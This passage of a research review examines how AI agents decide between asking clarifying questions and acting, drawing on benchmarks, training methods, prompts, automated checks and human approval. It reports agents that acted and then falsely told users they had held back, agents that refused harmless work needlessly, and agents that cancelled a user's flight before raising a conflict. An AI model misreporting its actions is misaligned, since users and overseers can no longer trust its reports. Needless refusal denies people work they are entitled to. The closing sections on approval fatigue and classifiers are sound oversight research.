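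The results are less informative about harmless work that agents blocked, because the 19.4% failure rate on tasks they should have done combines needless refusals with ordinary mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.7 on complete pairs, but with 65.4% for stopping and 90.5% for acting.

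Under the earlier rule, Claude's caution would suit work where errors are hard to notice, and Gemini's readiness to act would suit work where they show up at once. With the illustrative figures, an unnecessary question wastes 5 minutes. If the chance of noticing a wrong guess is 30%, the guess wastes an average of 423 minutes, as much as 85 unnecessary questions. If the chance is 99%, it wastes about 16 minutes, or three questions. However, Liu and colleagues count both questions and refusals as stopping, and a refusal can waste much more time than a question.

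Agents didn't adjust their caution in this way. They correctly stopped in 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. This fits the earlier finding that agents paid little attention to possible damage.

The timing of a question also matters. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before raising the problem, which left the user without a flight. Asking first would have taken the same few minutes.

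In 115 runs (2.6% of those in which the agent should have stopped), the agent took the action or delivered the work, then told the user it had held back. Such a message makes an error harder to catch, because the user has no reason to check for something they were told didn't happen.

### Going ahead without hiding the guess

An agent can often state its assumption and continue without interrupting the user. In the revenue example, it could report $3.3 million and write "April to June" beside the figure. If that label raised the chance of noticing a wrong period from 30% to 90%, the expected loss would fall from 84.6 minutes to 0.2 × (0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 600) = 13.8 minutes.

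A 5-minute question would still be better. But if the manager is in a meeting and an answer would take an hour, the agent should send the labelled figure. If the figure had no label, the agent should wait, because an hour is less than the 84.6 minutes it could expect to lose by sending it.

The agent could also calculate both averages and let the manager choose, reporting "$3.3 million for April to June, or $3.7 million for May to July". That takes a second query but doesn't interrupt the manager. This works when an instruction has few possible meanings and each takes little work to try, but not for "delete the old branch", because deleting both candidates would also remove the one the user wanted to keep.

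When an action changes something, the agent can choose a step that is easy to undo, such as moving files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them. A user who looks for a file a month later can then restore it in a minute. Reversibility helps much less when nobody discovers the mistake, even if it is as easy to fix as a wrong figure. In the second row of the first table, cutting the time needed to redo the work from 10 minutes to zero lowers the expected loss only from 84.6 to 84.0 minutes.

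An agent can also reduce the delay caused by asking if it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It could send the question about the quarter, then check the monthly figures and prepare the report while it waits. This requires a harness that lets the agent keep working after it asks a question.

### What developers tell agents to do

Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details itself while carefully controlling the effects of its actions. It should prefer reversible steps, act in proportion to the task and avoid bad surprises, and balance these aims against finishing quickly and well. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec is partly a target and that its models don't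 yet follow it fully.

Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec gave more direct advice about questions. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines from February 2025. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told agents to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask as appropriate. Its example was an agent that deletes a user's files after a request to "clean up my desktop".

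OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgement when instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand a user's intentions, which in effect means checking the available context before asking the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to asking has probably not changed much.

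OpenAI's guidance includes many of the same factors as the rule. Considering which actions depend on assumptions helps the agent judge q and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Preferring reversible steps reduces r and sometimes L, and the concern for speed reflects c. But OpenAI gives no threshold, so the agent must judge when a question is "appropriate".

The advice on side effects also gives little protection against silent errors in analysis. The revenue query only reads a database, so it has no side effects, and an agent could follow the advice perfectly and still report the wrong quarter. The February 2025 guideline about stating assumptions fits this case better.

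## Training, prompts and checks that change the behaviour

Developers can train an agent to decide when to ask questions, leave that decision to a separate agent, or change the prompt. They can also clarify the task, have software reject doubtful steps, or require a person to approve the agent's actions. These remedies address different errors, so one that improves an agent's questions may do nothing about a faulty calculation.

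### Rewarding useful questions

Trinh and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on HiL-Bench, a benchmark in which leading models had missed many of the planted gaps. They rewarded the model's questions instead of its finished work.

- A question about a planted gap earned 0.3 points.
- An irrelevant question, or one about a gap the model had already resolved, cost 0.1 points.
- At the end of the run, the model earned the share of gaps it had found, from 0 to 1.

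Suppose a task has four gaps and the model asks five questions, of which three resolve different gaps and two are irrelevant. The model earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45 points, while a model that asks nothing earns zero. Trinh and colleagues didn't use Ask-F1 itself as the reward because a single score for the whole run gives little information about which questions helped.

The rewards also determine how readily the model should ask. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end, while one that doesn't loses 0.1. A question with probability p of finding a gap is worth asking if 0.55p > 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 15%. This low threshold suits a user with time to answer. For a busier user, a developer could raise the penalty to 0.55 points, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

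Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, which is much smaller than the leading models, on 120 tasks in one domain, either databases or software, and tested it on 30 new tasks from each. In the domain it had trained on, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions for each useful one, and passed more tasks, even though the rewards didn't depend on finishing them. Training in either domain also improved its questions in the other, though by less.

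Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than rules for one domain. The transfer between domains supports this, but every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps and the same tool for asking about them, so the model may partly have learned to expect gaps. Testing it on complete instructions, where it should ask nothing, would help distinguish the two explanations. Each domain also has only 30 test tasks, so a single task changes the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points.

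This kind of training needs people to remove details from instructions and record what was removed. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a 2026 conference paper, instead rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later tool calls more reliable.

Better questions can't help where agents see no reason to ask, as in most of the AM-Bench runs with a missing constraint.

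### A separate agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) divided the work between two agents. An intent agent monitors the record of the run for signs of missing information, while a main agent explores and edits the code.

They tested this arrangement on bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, after removing important details. The table shows the share of bugs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed in the OpenHands harness.

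| Bug report and agents | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Incomplete report, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
| Incomplete report, one agent that could ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete report, two agents | 69.4% |
| Complete report | 70.4% |

The two agents recovered 14.6 of the 15.6 percentage points lost to the missing details. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study, reports a similar result for Kimi K2.6. Its success rate rose from 61.6% with one agent to 69.4% with two, compared with 72.8% when the reports were complete.

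The article also reports that the two Claude agents asked questions in 68.8% of tasks, about three per task. In the tasks where they asked nothing, they fixed 76.9% of bugs, almost the same as the 77.6% fixed by an agent that couldn't ask, so the questions they skipped were mostly unnecessary. The Kimi agents fixed the same share of bugs overall, but they asked in 87% of tasks, with 8.7 questions each, which took far more of the user's time.

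The system with two Claude agents asked 42% of its questions early in the run and 43% in the middle. The single Claude agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it was more likely to have built something on a wrong assumption.

The design helped much less on another benchmark, CONTRA, where Fang and colleagues tried it with four models on programming puzzles. It raised the average share of gaps found from 19.3% with a plain prompt to 23.6%, but lowered the share of questions that were on target from 41.6% to 33.0%. A bug report stripped of its details may be easier to recognise as incomplete than a puzzle that lacks only a rule for breaking ties.

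### Running code to choose the questions

Fang and colleagues' own method uses program runs to decide which questions matter, and it could be applied to the online shop's "10% discount on orders over $100".

1. A model lists possible questions, such as whether an order of exactly $100 qualifies, and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It removes questions that don't concern the program's behaviour or that the request already answers.
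3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other. It runs all six on the same test orders.
4. It keeps the question if at least two programs in each group agree on a price and the two groups' prices differ. For an order of exactly $100, the prices would be $90 and $100.
5. It asks up to five of the remaining questions and skips any that an earlier reply has made unnecessary.

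A question about whether to discount each item or the total would probably fail at the fourth step, because the customer pays the same amount apart from rounding.

Averaged over the four models, this method found 38.0% of the gaps, and 45.4% of its questions were on target. Both figures were higher than for any of the three alternatives. With GPT-5-mini, leaving out the program runs lowered the share of on-target questions from 36.2% to 28.0%, though the model found slightly more gaps.

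The method still missed most gaps, and it can't test a question that the model never lists. It also only suits tasks that an agent can safely try in several ways, such as the revenue query, where running it for both quarters would show that the choice changes the answer.

### Making "no change" an acceptable result

A prompt can also affect whether an agent stops when there is nothing to do. In March 2026, ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich, gave agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 24% of cases. When the prompt told it to check whether the bug still existed and make a change only if it did, the figure rose to 77%.

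Telling the model to reproduce the bug before fixing it, without saying that it could stop, raised the rate only to 30%. A later paper from the same group, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, found the same pattern on 200 tasks. The table shows how often agents correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
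| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change | 80.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini started from a much higher rate in this test than in the earlier one, so the rise from 24% to 77% isn't a general estimate of the instruction's effect. The earlier test included newer and less familiar projects, which may explain part of the difference.

According to a language model that classified the logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs when told to reproduce and fix it, and in 81.0% when it was also allowed to make no change. This permission seems to have mattered because it made Claude much more likely to act on what it noticed, though it hardly affected how often Claude noticed.

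The same prompt made results worse when an earlier fix was wrong, even though it told the models to fix the bug if it was still there. In 150 such tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the faulty code alone in 81.3% of cases, up from 70.7% when it was given only the bug report. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

Doug Seven, a developer of AI coding tools, argues in *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* that the jump to 77% shows the model already had the ability and the original instruction was the problem. The results for faulty fixes count against this, because agents with the better instruction still often failed to tell working code from broken code. Instructions also work best for situations their author foresees, and a manager who thought to warn the agent about fiscal quarters could have asked for the fiscal quarter instead.

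Other prompts can improve results in some projects and worsen them in others, which an average can hide. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write a failing test before editing code, its success rate rose by 4 to 6 percentage points in three projects but fell by 8 to 10 in two others. Writing the test raised the average number of steps from 10.5 to 17.2, which left less of the agent's budget for difficult repairs.

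### Prompting agents to mention problems in the data

Some gaps concern facts about the data that the user may not know, such as a missing year or a change of units. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) introduces DiscRun-Bench, which tests whether agents report such problems without a hint. The tasks in each of its ten groups use the same data, but only some prompts hint at a problem. The benchmark scores whether the data are correct separately from whether the warnings are adequate.

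In one example, a file lists the companies in the S&P 500 share index, with all the companies for a given date in one cell. An agent that reads only the first name in each cell would produce a normal-looking table of returns for one company instead of the whole index.

Agents mention some data problems without being prompted, but prompting helps. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 57.1% of the problems that the prompt didn't name and 75.9% of those it was supposed to report after a hint. The kind of problem mattered too. Haiku missed only 1 of 19 problems with units, but it missed all 18 cases in which the documentation described the wrong file format. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, missed 18 of 19 file-format cases.

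Chen and Arifuzzaman then changed the harness so that Haiku wrote a plan before starting, covering the goals, the likely files and the topics its answer should address. The plan included no task-specific hints beyond those in the prompt. After doing the work, Haiku checked its answer and could try again. The share of problems it mentioned rose from 57.1% to 73.9% without a hint in the prompt and from 75.9% to 93.4% with one.

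Its average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90. Planning accounted for 57% of that gain, while checking the answer and retrying accounted for only 6%. Much of the rest came from software that accepted answers with minor formatting errors, which is unrelated to noticing problems.

The new harness didn't help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The scoring program looked for keywords, so it could miss a warning in unusual wording. A warning only helps if the user reads it and understands what it means for the result.

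### Clarifying desktop tasks

Clearer instructions can also make an agent's success less dependent on luck. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. They used a measure called Pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If a task has c successes in n runs, its score is

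C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Pass^k is the average of these scores over all tasks. With three runs per task, Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate and Pass^3 is the share of tasks that succeed all three times. An agent that succeeded in two of three runs on every task would have a Pass^1 of 67% and a Pass^3 of zero.

The researchers tested two ways of making the tasks clearer. They rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, or they let agents retry a failed task up to five times. Some agents learned only that an attempt had failed, while others also got an explanation from a simulated user. The table shows Pass^3.

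| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 most, and also raised its Pass^1 from 57.6% to 68.1%. Kimi's gain in Pass^3 was small and could be due to chance. All three models did best when they could retry with an explanation. Some of that improvement came from the extra attempts, but the explanations added 4 to 14 percentage points over retries without them.

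These figures probably overstate how much a real user could help. The researchers used the scoring program to write the clearer instructions, and the simulated user also had information from the scoring. A real user often can't state every requirement so exactly, and may not realise that an attempt has failed. Retries also help little after an action that is hard to reverse, such as a bank transfer to the wrong account.

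### Turning silent errors into visible ones

Software can sometimes flag errors that would otherwise produce no message. RADAR, a data analysis system from Yan and colleagues, makes an agent declare the inputs and settings for each operation. RADAR compares them with what it has already recorded about the data, then responds in one of three ways.

- **It rejects the operation.** Suppose an agent selects rows where the country is "United States", but the data contain only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR rejects the filter and returns the values that exist. It does so only if it has a complete list, because a value missing from a sample may appear elsewhere.
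- **It returns a warning.** If a query finds no rows, RADAR examines the values involved and reports possible causes. The agent decides what to do, since an empty result can be correct.
- **It attempts a repair.** If a query fails to run or a file loads incorrectly, a language model may try to fix it. RADAR rejects a repaired query that uses different data sources.

A complete list of values would have exposed the wrong region code that Granite 4 Small guessed in Roig's study.

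Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, the agent that produced the 580 failed runs, using the same model on all 1,054 tasks. Silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR, and tasks with no answer fell from 84 to 24. The count of unanswered tasks matters because a system could reduce silent errors by giving up more often.

The checks account for only part of the improvement. RADAR also searches the data more carefully before starting and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Without that search, silent errors rose from 289 to 409, a larger increase than without the checks.

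RADAR reduced errors in transforming data, such as bad merges, much more than errors in choosing the scope or selecting data. Among delivered answers, transformation errors fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while scope and selection errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The revenue mistake is of the second kind. April, May and June all exist in the table, so nothing in the query would cause RADAR to reject it.

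### Why a check can share the mistake

If an agent writes its own check for the revenue query, it will assume the calendar quarter again, so the check will pass, as with the test of the $100 discount.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread the request, and its own check passes 95% of the time whichever reading is right. After a pass, the chance of a misreading is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 20%

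The check has provided no evidence about the reading. Now suppose the finance department writes a check from the company's fiscal calendar. It passes 95% of the time when the agent has the right quarter and 5% when it doesn't. After a pass, the chance of a misreading is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 1.3%

The agent's own check can catch an arithmetic mistake or a missing month. A check can catch a misread instruction only if the expected result comes from outside the agent, such as from the user or a published report. A second copy of the same model may not be independent enough, because it may well misread the instruction in the same way.

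Writing more tests doesn't guarantee better work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests in 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote tests in only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the tests, but it shows that an agent can do well without writing many.

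### Asking a person to approve

Human approval is an independent check only if the person examines what the agent is about to do. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to approval fatigue, where "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving."

A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with the 93% that Ji and colleagues cited. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

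A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. In a post about the new default, Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

The classifier is a good reason to rely less on routine approvals for safety, but it doesn't prevent misread instructions. A query that pulls data for the wrong quarter isn't dangerous, so a classifier built to detect dangerous actions should let it through. A permission request may not help either, because it shows the user the command but not the interpretation behind it.

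Users seem to examine plans more closely than permission requests. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. Users will reject some plans because they prefer another approach, not because the agent misunderstood them. Still, a plan that includes "average monthly revenue for April to June" gives the manager a chance to correct the dates before the agent starts.

Ji and colleagues advise keeping a person in the loop for shared control systems, but approval fatigue can also weaken this check. If the agent asks about every harmless command as well, the person may approve a change to those systems without reading it. The person would have a better chance of catching a mistake if the agent made fewer requests and each one stated what the change will affect and whether it can be undone.
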